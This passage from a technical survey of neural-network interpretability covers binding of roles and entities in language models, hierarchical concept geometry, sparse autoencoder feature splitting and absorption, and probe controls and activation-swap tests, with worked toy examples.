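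The companion study included inputs with several new pairs. The encoders did better than chance for almost all the networks, including seven language models given lists and sentences. The exceptions were a transformer that interleaved letters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic. This is good evidence that the networks reuse something about a word across positions.

However, the researchers held the pairs out only when fitting the encoder, and the pairs could have been in the networks' training data. A network might learn systematically related vectors for the combinations it was trained on and still not produce a suitable vector for a new one. McCoy and colleagues suggest this as one reason networks with compositional representations often generalise poorly. In one study they cite, networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

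### Who chooses the roles?

In both 2026 studies, the researchers specified the roles by hand. If every sentence follows the template of "the actor will see the chef", the subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so a good fit doesn't show whether a network records grammar or word order. McCoy and colleagues separated the two by varying the sentence structure. Roles based on word order fitted the language models' representations at the full stop substantially better than grammatical roles did.

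A good fit also doesn't prove that a network uses all the information in the chosen roles. If a network records only positions from the left, roles that combine positions from both ends will fit it perfectly, because the encoder can ignore the extra information.

The most demanding test in the companion study used GPT-OSS on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. When McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations for the variable part of each prompt with approximations at every layer, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. This result required task-specific roles, such as "second letter in the list assigned to x", which came from a parser the researchers had written. The activations are therefore arranged as if the model had computed these roles, but the test does not explain how it does so.

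They could also edit the roles. Starting from "the economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edits to fillers and roles, the average success rate was 90%. Editing the activations at a word was usually enough to change that word, but moving a word to a new role also required editing later tokens. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread more widely than information about the words.

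Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for shared structure in the network trained on Othello games. An ordinary set of linear probes uses 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Their probe instead learns one vector per square and one per state, and combines them by multiplication. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Most of this saving doesn't depend on shared structure. Only the differences between the three states' scores matter, so linear probes need only two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters in total. The rest of the saving comes from fitting the 64 square vectors into 52 dimensions. More interestingly, the arrangement of the square vectors reflected the rows and columns of the board,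 even though the probe was not given this layout.

### Other ways to store the same information

Wattenberg and Viégas survey several alternatives to tensor products. The table shows how some of them could represent "dog bites man".

| Scheme | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Matrix binding | A·dog + B·man, with a fixed matrix for each role |
| Binary code | dog ⊕ P(man), where P shuffles the digits and ⊕ gives 1 where two digits differ |
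| Pointer | At "bites", the positions of the subject and object |
| Shared identifier | A matching label at "dog" and at "subject of bites" |

The tensor product encoder can't distinguish tensor product binding from matrix binding. If the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), W splits into two blocks, A and B, and the formula becomes A·dog + B·man plus the offset, which is matrix binding. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major schemes in this family are special cases of the formula, given suitable vectors and W. They accept that a good fit supports the family rather than any particular member.

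Under matrix binding, the same concept appears along two directions, such as dog and A·dog, which Wattenberg and Viégas call *echo features*. This complicates the search for features, because a probe might find one direction while the network's output depends mostly on the other. A direction that predicts the network's behaviour well could then be a poor choice for changing it.

### Identifiers in language models

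Matrix and tensor schemes pack a whole structure into one vector. A transformer has a vector for every token, so it could leave each word's content where it is and add a label. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such labels, which they call *binding IDs*. In a typical prompt, Alice's home is the French capital, Bob's is the Thai capital, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. In their account, the activations are approximately

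Alice + p₁, France + c₁, Bob + p₂, Thailand + c₂,

where p₁ and c₁ are the forms that the first identifier takes for people and countries. To say where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches Bob's. Addition is enough here because the four vectors stay separate. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that attention does the matching, since it compares vectors by multiplying them.

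To test this, they estimated c₂ − c₁ by averaging over many prompts, then added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the countries' identifiers without changing the countries. They did the same for the people. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30b, measured against the original pairing.

| Identifiers swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
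|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Either swap alone made the model mix up the two people's cities, and the two swaps together cancelled out. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The identifiers also partly transferred between tasks. With three people, identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own identifiers and 33% for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task where the model used a different binding mechanism.

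Later studies concluded that models find a bound pair by its place in the list, such as "second pair". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that this works poorly in long lists. They designed pairs of prompts in which different mechanisms would lead to different answers:

- Original prompt: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
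- Second prompt: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the activations at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put them into the model's run on the original prompt. If these activations encode a position ("second pair"), the model should say "jam". If they encode the name in the question (Ann), it should say "ale". If they already point to the answer, it should say "pie".

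In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There, the positional signal was spread over several neighbouring groups, and the model relied more on the name and the direct pointer. The pointer is needed because the model can attend only to earlier tokens. When it processes "Tim", it hasn't yet read "tea", so it can't store what Tim loves at that token to help answer a question like "Who loves tea?"

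Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combined all three signals predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Feng and Steinhardt's prompts had only two or three pairs, and the positional signal is reliable enough in such short lists to hide the other two signals.

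## Can hierarchies of concepts be found in a language model's features?

An apple is a kind of fruit, and a noun phrase is part of a sentence. Both relations form trees. A language model could store the tree of kinds once, along with its vocabulary, because that tree is the same in every sentence. The tree of parts changes with the sentence, so the model would have to compute it each time, as capsule networks were meant to do for images.

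### Parse trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a sentence's tree of parts in the vectors a network computes for its words. They used dependency trees, in which each word is attached below the word it modifies or completes, and a word plus everything below it forms a phrase. In "the hungry chef slept", both "the" and "hungry" are attached to "chef", which is attached to "slept". "The" and "hungry" are therefore two links apart in the tree, although they are adjacent in the sentence.

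The probe fits a matrix B so that ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² is as close as possible to the number of links between words i and j. Squared distances can match a tree exactly. We give each link its own perpendicular direction of length 1, and make each word the sum of the links between it and the top of the tree:

slept = (0, 0, 0), chef = (1, 0, 0), the = (1, 1, 0), hungry = (1, 0, 1).

The difference between "the" and "hungry" is (0, 1, −1), whose squared length is 2, as it should be.

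The researcher reads a tree from a new sentence by joining the words that the probe places closest together. With BERT, an early transformer, this recovered roughly 80% of the links, while linking each word to the next one recovers about half. The probe learned B from sentences with labelled trees, so the result shows that the trees can be decoded, not that BERT uses them.

More recent evidence on syntax is mixed. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, word order fitted better than grammatical roles, though they looked only at a single vector at the end of each sentence, not at the vectors of all its words. The probe's basic idea also seems to work for hierarchies of kinds. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) cites a study in which a linear transformation of a language model's activations recovered distances in WordNet, a database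 that arranges English words from general kinds to specific ones.

### Kinds as perpendicular refinements

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activations with a vector for that token. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predicted how these token vectors encode kinds. If we steer a model from "fish" to "bird", we change which animal it is likely to mention, but we shouldn't change the probability that it mentions an animal. The step from fish to bird should therefore be perpendicular to the direction for animals. For example, the vectors could be

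animal = (2, 0, 0), bird = (2, 1, 0), fish = (2, 0, 1).

Then bird − fish is (0, 1, −1) and bird − animal is (0, 1, 0), and both are perpendicular to animal. As in the parse tree, each vector is its parent's vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. In slides on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) add that steps at different levels, such as plant to animal and fish to bird, should also be perpendicular to each other.

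Park and colleagues (2025) whitened the token vectors of the language model Gemma 2B and estimated a vector for each of 957 WordNet concepts from the words that belong to it. When they subtracted a parent concept's vector from its child's, the cosine between the result and the parent's vector was close to zero, as predicted. They also tested LLaMA-3.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. In a reply, Park confirmed part of this. If we shuffle the words, a "child" might be {dog, sandwich, running} and its "parent" the same three words plus France, scientist and diamond. The vectors are still perpendicular in the predicted way. This is probably because the space has so many dimensions that, for any small group of words, some direction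 gives every word in the group the same score. The child's words are also in the parent's group, so they have the same score as the parent's other words, whatever they mean.

Park therefore split the data when estimating the vectors, so that a child's words were no longer all included among its parent's. Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma using a random 70% of each concept's words. The cosines stayed near zero for true pairs but not for randomly chosen parents. However, each of a child's words still had a 70% chance of being in its parent's sample, while a random parent would share few or none of them, so the comparison doesn't fully separate meaning from shared words. If the two vectors are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −0.71, so a value near zero is mainly evidence that the child's vector contains the parent's.

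### A tree from word counts

Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry exists but offer a simpler explanation, which is that words close to each other in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. In their model of a small tree of organisms, the association between two words falls by about 71% with each extra link between them. They prove that if association depends only on distance in a symmetrical tree and falls as that distance grows, the main directions of variation separate large branches first, then smaller ones.

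We can check this on seven words: organism, its children plant and animal, and their children flower, tree, bird and fish. With Nava and Wyart's fitted numbers, the direction that all seven words share has a variance of about 3.5. The direction that separates plants from animals has a variance of 2.7, and those that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish have 1.8 each. The plant-animal split has a higher variance than the two finer splits because more pairs of related words lie on the same side of it.

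The predicted pattern appeared in simple word vectors built from co-occurrence counts, and in Gemma's token vectors, across many 15-word trees taken from WordNet. Vectors made from the fitted formula alone also approximately passed Park and colleagues' orthogonality test. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce the geometry. Nava and Wyart also claim that usefulness to the model does not drive the geometry. This doesn't follow, because co-occurrence and usefulness could both lead a model trained to predict text to arrange its words this way.

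All these tests use isolated words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". The paper instead fits a linear map from the representation of a child concept (Babe Ruth) in an earlier layer to that of its parent (baseball player) in a later one.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

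So far, people have supplied the tree and looked for it in the model. Sparse autoencoders might reveal one without being given it. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, turns a vector of activations h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of z are called *latents*, and each one adds its own direction, a column of W₂, to the reconstruction. The set of directions is the *dictionary*. Training minimises the average of

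‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where a larger λ leads to fewer and weaker latents. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

The dictionary's size affects which concepts it contains. A latent for mathematics in a small SAE may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one, which is called *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a simple case in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". This splitting does little harm, since the two latents together still cover the letter.

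### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found a worse problem in another SAE, where a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" doesn't fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the one that a linear probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main "S" latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "S" direction. When the researchers removed that component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

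They call this *feature absorption*. A researcher who looked at the words that activate the "S" latent most strongly would conclude that it detects the letter, and would have no reason to suspect that it misses some words.

The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such gaps. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" has h = f₁ + f₂, and other S words have h = f₁. Chanin and colleagues considered a family of SAEs in which δ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of absorption:

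z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂)·h), z₂ = ReLU(f₂·h), ĥ = z₁f₁ + z₂(f₂ + δf₁).

For "short", z₁ is 1 − δ and z₂ is 1, so

ĥ = (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂.

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, but the activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is smallest when δ is 1.

| Input | Latents without absorption | Latents with full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Other S words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

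In one toy experiment, the general feature was present in 25% of the data and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Full absorption lowers the average sum of activations from 0.30 to 0.25. Many SAEs require every dictionary direction to have length 1, which forces z₂ up to 1.41, but the sum is then 0.27, still below 0.30. The toy SAE learned absorption when trained on this data, but it recovered every feature correctly when all of them occurred independently.

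Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases where the general latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates, so it probably misses many cases.

### When one direction replaces several

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derived a threshold for absorption, by which they mean a general direction replacing specific ones. Chanin and colleagues' examples of absorption show nearly the opposite, with a specific latent taking over the function of a general one.

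Suppose that apple, banana and pear share a "fruit" direction v, and each adds its own perpendicular direction rᵢ, scaled by α. If k of them are active at once, the representation is

x = kv + α Σ rᵢ,

with the sum over the active children. The objective charges λ for every active latent, however strong it is. An SAE with one latent per child reconstructs x perfectly and pays λk. An SAE with a single latent for fruit pays λ, plus an error of α²k for losing the differences between the children. The single latent is cheaper when λ + α²k is less than λk, or

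λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.5 for three, and it approaches 1 as more become active. The table shows the costs when λ is 1.8.

| Active children | One latent per child | One shared latent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | None |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.33 |

The same penalty therefore keeps two active fruits separate but merges three. But this comparison covers only two pure strategies, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues say it doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found.

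The formula agreed with a simulation within 15% in all 30 settings, but the simulation compared the same two quantities, so agreement was almost guaranteed. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test. They switched strategy close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had 16 children, they kept the parent's direction alongside some of the children's.

The results for a real language model, Pythia-160m, are harder to interpret. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues preregistered a prediction that their measure would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the threshold, but the correlation was +0.41, which they traced to the effect of family size. They then developed a new measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's directions match a family's shared direction and its children's directions. On new WordNet families, its correlation with the estimated threshold was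 −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Random groups of words did not reproduce this result, so it probably reflects something about real families. However, the estimated threshold used family size in place of k, and the correlations controlled for family size, so they mostly test α rather than how the threshold changes with the number of active children.

### Matryoshka and Tree SAEs

In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues introduced *Matryoshka* SAEs, which divide the latents into ordered groups. The first group must reconstruct the input alone, the first two must reconstruct it together, and so on. This discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains the "S" latent and a later group contains the "short" latent. If the "S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the first group can't reconstruct any of that word.

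In Chanin and colleagues' family of SAEs, the first group's squared error on "short" is 1 + δ². Absorption now adds δ² to the loss and subtracts λδ, so if both reconstructions are weighted equally, the loss is lowest at δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the best δ is 0.05 instead of 1.

The same change may encourage the kind of merging that *HiPACE* describes. If the first group already contains the shared direction, including a child's own direction adds a penalty of λ and removes an error of α². The threshold therefore falls to α². With two active children and α = 1, it falls from 2 to 1. This assumes that the first latent learns the shared direction.

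*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree into the dictionary. Each latent either attaches directly to the root or has a parent in an earlier layer, and it can fire only when its parent fires. A child therefore can't fire while its own parent is off, although a latent for "short" could still have a different parent and absorb the letter feature. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the layers up to each level must reconstruct the input. During training, the method moves unused children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

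Cao and colleagues compared several SAEs on GPT-2 small, most of them with 24,576 latents. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had much less splitting and absorption than a standard TopK SAE, and performed about equally well. The Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately. In the four-level Matryoshka SAE with 32 active latents per token, about 21 of the 32 came from the first 1,536, which make up 6% of the dictionary. Tree SAEs had more latents that never fired, which the researchers attribute to the rigid structure.

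In the Tree SAEs, children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time. If this is typical of real families, usually only one child is active at a time. A shared latent is never more efficient in that case, so the *HiPACE* threshold doesn't apply.

### False parents

A common way to find a tree in a finished dictionary is to look for pairs in which the child fires only when the parent does. Cao and colleagues show that this test is not enough. One latent fires on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children include two latents for more specific expressions of time, but also one for political words like "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent is weakly active on those words and the method counts any activity, however weak. Another latent has no clear meaning but fires on 20% of all tokens, so it appears to be the parent of many others.

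Their second condition is that the parent must help reconstruct the child's concept. To test this, they train a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and check that the parent's and child's dictionary directions are both among the five that align best with the probe. The political latent fails this test. Alignment alone isn't enough either, because a latent for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligns better with the "Monday" probe than the time latent does.

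Tree SAEs had many more pairs that met both conditions than the other SAEs, partly because Cao and colleagues designed the training to satisfy those conditions. Some pairs in the built-in tree still fail them.

### Does the tree belong to the model or the dictionary?

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires. In a true hierarchy, the child's set lies inside the parent's. The researchers examined 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B using first letters, where the correct nesting is known because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For 99.99% of absorbing latents, the token set neither lay inside the parent's set nor contained it.

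This number is less surprising given what absorption means: another latent fires where the parent fails to, so the absorbing latent's set can't lie inside the parent's. It is more informative that about half of the tokens in the absorbing latents' sets didn't start with the letter. For instance, one latent for "st" also fires on "estanding". This doesn't fit the explanation in which "short" always comes with "starts with S". A latent that added the "S" direction to words without an initial S would make their reconstruction worse.

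Part of the mismatch may come from the labels. The SAE's "S" latent seems to mean roughly "s near the start", so "estanding" could fit the model's concept but not ours. In TopK SAEs, absorption can also occur because other latents outrank the parent's latent, even though the parent's score on the tokens it misses is usually positive.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then matched each group of tokens to the smallest latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. Of 58,104 nested pairs of groups, only 0.8% had latents strictly nested in the same way. In 39% of pairs, both groups had the same latent. Tokens that start with "tw" often ended up under the latent for "w", not "t", because latents also respond to the second letter.

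A dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce a hierarchy where the data has none. Researchers trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with no cluster nested inside another. The region the SAE assigned to an inner cluster covered 92–95% of its outer neighbours, while the regions of outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their inner ones. The inner clusters looked like parents of the outer ones because of their position and the way latents divide up the space.

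Yet some of the relations in real dictionaries are meaningful. When most of the tokens that one latent fired on also activated a second latent, and the second fired on under 1% of all tokens, the second represented a more general concept in 70% of cases. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. But 87% of latents fell under a latent that fired on at least 1% of tokens.

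The dictionary therefore seems to contain fragments of a real hierarchy but not a reliable tree. A tree may also be the wrong structure, because "tw" tokens belong both with tokens that start with "t" and with tokens that have a "w" near the start. WordNet also allows a concept to have several parents, so Nava and Wyart had to choose one for each concept before testing their theory. A Tree SAE allows only one parent per latent, so it will return a tree whether or not the model has one.

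One check would be to train several SAEs on the same activations and keep only the parent–child pairs that recur. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues cite work in which independently trained SAEs broke down the same activations inconsistently, so many pairs might not recur. Pairs that did recur could still reflect a bias common to all SAEs, as the clusters in the plane show. They would be more convincing if they also appeared in measurements that don't use a dictionary, such as the directions linear probes find for the parent and child concepts.

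## How can we tell that a network uses the parts we find?

To show that a network uses a part, we have to change the activations and check the output. We first run some easier checks, because they can show whether a probe's success reflects anything about the network.

### What a probe's success could mean

A flexible enough probe can succeed by memorising the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training probes to predict the labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A word's grammar gives no clue to its random label, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*.

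| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at grammar, but the flexible one could have done much of the grammar task by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels are an odd comparison, because the best model for the control task only memorises. The control task always gives "love" the same label, although it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences.

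A probe can also succeed by reading a correlated property. Suppose 80% of the squares in a dataset are red and 80% of the circles are blue. A probe that only detects shape will classify colour with 80% accuracy. To check for this, we can shuffle the colour labels among the squares, and separately among the circles, and train a new probe. If the new probe also reaches 80%, the original probe's accuracy is no evidence that it reads colour. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to probes that might only detect an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes did better than probes trained on labels shuffled within each position.

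Two other controls are common. An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much a probe can read before the network has learned anything (the survey of vision models used one as its baseline). Testing on held-out combinations shows whether the same readout works in new contexts, which it doesn't in code C. Failure to *name* a new combination is less informative, because a system with separate parts for colour and shape may still call a blue circle red if it has learned to expect red things (Pavlick 2022, *No One Metric is Enough!*).

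### Swapping one component

A probe could pass all these controls and still read something the network ignores. The causal test for a colour component goes as follows:

1. Choose a base picture and a source picture that differ in both factors, such as a blue circle and a red square.
2. Locate the colour component, using other pictures.
3. Predict the output if only the colour of the base picture changed. Here it is "red circle".
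4. Run the network on both pictures, and replace the base picture's colour component with the source's.
5. Let the later layers finish the computation, and compare the output with the prediction.

This is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching. If the component is a direction v of length 1, the new representation is

h′ = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v.

In code B, the blue circle is (0, −2), the red square is (0, 2), and the colour direction is (1, 1)/√2. The swap adds (2, 2) to the blue circle and gives (2, 0), which is exactly the code for a red circle.

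| Output after the swap | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Red circle | Success: the output depends on this component for colour but not for shape |
| Blue circle | No effect: the network ignores the component, or has another copy of the colour |
| Red square | Spillover: the component also carries shape |
| Blue square | The component carries shape and not colour |

The source needs to be a square. If it were a red circle, copying the entire representation would also produce "red circle", so we couldn't detect spillover. We should also try a source with the same colour as the original input, such as a blue square. Copying its colour should change nothing.

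A failed swap may only mean that we swapped the wrong part of the code. In code B, swapping the first unit has no effect because it is 0 for both pictures, and swapping the second turns the blue circle into a red square. Neither result shows that code B lacks a colour component.

A successful swap also does not prove that the network stores colour and shape separately. In code C, the colour direction is (½, ½, −½, −½), and the swap turns the blue circle's (0, 0, 0, 1) into (½, ½, −½, ½). If the network identifies colours and shapes by adding up the relevant pairs of units, it still outputs "red circle". If it identifies each picture by its most active unit, three pictures tie. The swap therefore tests how later layers use the code, and we need the tests of additivity to find out how the code is built.

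Researchers have run swaps like this on real networks. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) describes a swap in vision transformers that judge whether two objects are the same. The base and source images both have the answer "different", but moving the right colour from the source to the base should produce "same", so copying the source's answer cannot succeed. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), exchanging the position codes of two objects made a vision-language model report the other object's colour, with 93–99% effectiveness in the relevant layers.

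*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports a failed attempt to transfer an intermediate value between problems by copying an activation. In one example, the model had to add 3 to an intermediate value of 2. The copied activation came from a problem whose intermediate value was 12 and whose final answer was 11. If the activation carried the intermediate value, the model should have answered 15. An answer of 11 would have meant that it carried the source problem's final answer. Across 16 pairs of problems, no combination of the eight layers and three positions tested produced the predicted answers.

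### Probe directions can be poor handles

The direction that best predicts a property is often a bad one to swap. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why by looking at the weight w that a linear regression gives to each principal direction of the activations:

w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the property, s² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.9, and ignores one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.9 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the ignored direction, although that direction explains only 1% of the property's variance (if the property also has variance 1). When λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.89 and 0.10.

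In a test on Llama-2-7B, researchers swapped the component corresponding to a person's birth year and checked which decade the model then predicted. For comparison, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it produces the desired output.

| Direction | Error in predicting the year | Error after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
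| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe without a penalty was the most accurate, but swapping along it was no better than doing nothing. Part of its accuracy must be overfitting, since it had 4,096 weights and the researchers scored it on the same 8,000 examples they used to fit it. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened in a small transformer for which they could list every possible input. They also chose the penalty that made swaps work best, so the middle row shows what a probe can achieve rather than what a researcher would get by default. Even DAS had a typical error of about two and a half decades.

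Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found a similar contrast with coloured shapes. They tried to make three models identify a red square as a blue triangle, for example. An attempt succeeded only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one, and still identified a third object correctly.

| Direction | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
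|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Probe, reduced to ten dimensions | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Average of the object's representations | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

An additive code for six colours and six shapes needs ten dimensions. Restricting the probes to the ten main dimensions of their 36 vectors made them far more effective, which suggests that the parts of these vectors the models respond to are roughly additive. The comparison between probes and averages is less controlled, because the researchers trained the colour probes on pictures of several objects but computed the averages from pictures of single objects.

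These swaps changed colour and shape together. In a separate test, Savietto and colleagues changed only the colour in 60 real photographs, using averages from artificial images, and the models reported the new colour in 85–96% of trials. This is good evidence that the colour component works across shapes. But the researchers asked the models only about colour, so the success rate doesn't measure whether the change also affected other properties.

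Probes can sometimes identify where to intervene to change a network's behavior. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which probes were at least 99.9% accurate. Swapping activations along a single direction worked in one model, but intervening on single directions or larger subspaces had no selective effect in the other.

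### When a successful swap misleads

A swap can combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a class of inputs fills a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use.

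*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network where this happens. We can adapt it to colour, with −1 for blue and 1 for red. One unit copies the colour but has no connection to the output. Another is connected to the output but is always 0. A third carries the colour to the output and does all the work:

output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit).

The code for blue is (−1, 0, −1) and the code for red is (1, 0, 1). Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (1, 1, 0) to the blue code, giving (0, 1, −1). The output is now 2 − 1 = 1, or "red", although the swap did not change the third unit, which normally determines the output. We can check for this by removing the disconnected first unit from the direction and repeating the swap. The effect disappears because only the second unit remains in the direction, and it is 0 for both colours.

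Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models so that they could tell which swaps depended on the pathways. In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful swaps found by distributed alignment search (DAS) relied mostly on the planted pathways when individual units showed abnormal activity. DAS had been trained on the modified models, and its objective rewards any route to the right answer.

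Two common measures of how far the swapped activations were from normal ones failed to detect the problem, scoring 0.21–0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Restricting later units to their range in normal runs and checking whether the answer stayed the same worked better. This test scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of activations was abnormal.

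Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't show how often it happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

A larger effect is not necessarily better evidence. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied cases where swapping a learned part changes the output more than swapping the whole state. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. In a small Qwen model, a DAS direction for the sentiment of film reviews had about three times the effect of the whole state. Most such excess disappeared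 when they trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead of rewarding larger effects. They therefore recommend reporting a whole-state swap next to every partial one. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) also makes a useful comparison with a random subspace of the same size.

### Four tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, combined several of these ideas. They started from Fodor's account, in which concepts apply to things in the world, serve as parts of other concepts, and cause behaviour. Their images belonged to 18 classes with invented names, one for each combination of three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, consists of smooth ovals in a horizontal layout. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained.

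| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Changing a property in the image changes the name correctly | About 98% accurate |
| Reuse | A detector for a property works on classes left out of its training | About 75% with one training class per value, higher with more |
| Modularity | Removing one property leaves the others readable | Mostly passed |
| Causal role | Removing a property stops the system from telling apart classes that differ only in it | All five failed |

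Grounding depended on the training data. When 99% of the training images in each class had that class's own colour, the pretrained networks' accuracy on images where colour was not linked to class fell to about 75%, still far above the 5.6% expected from guessing.

The failure on the causal test is striking because the modularity test used the same removal method. After the researchers removed layout, a layout detector failed as it should, but the system could still name classes that differed only in layout. One explanation they suggest is that the networks store "dax" as a separate symbol alongside its parts and rely on that symbol for naming, which would be like having codes A and C at once.

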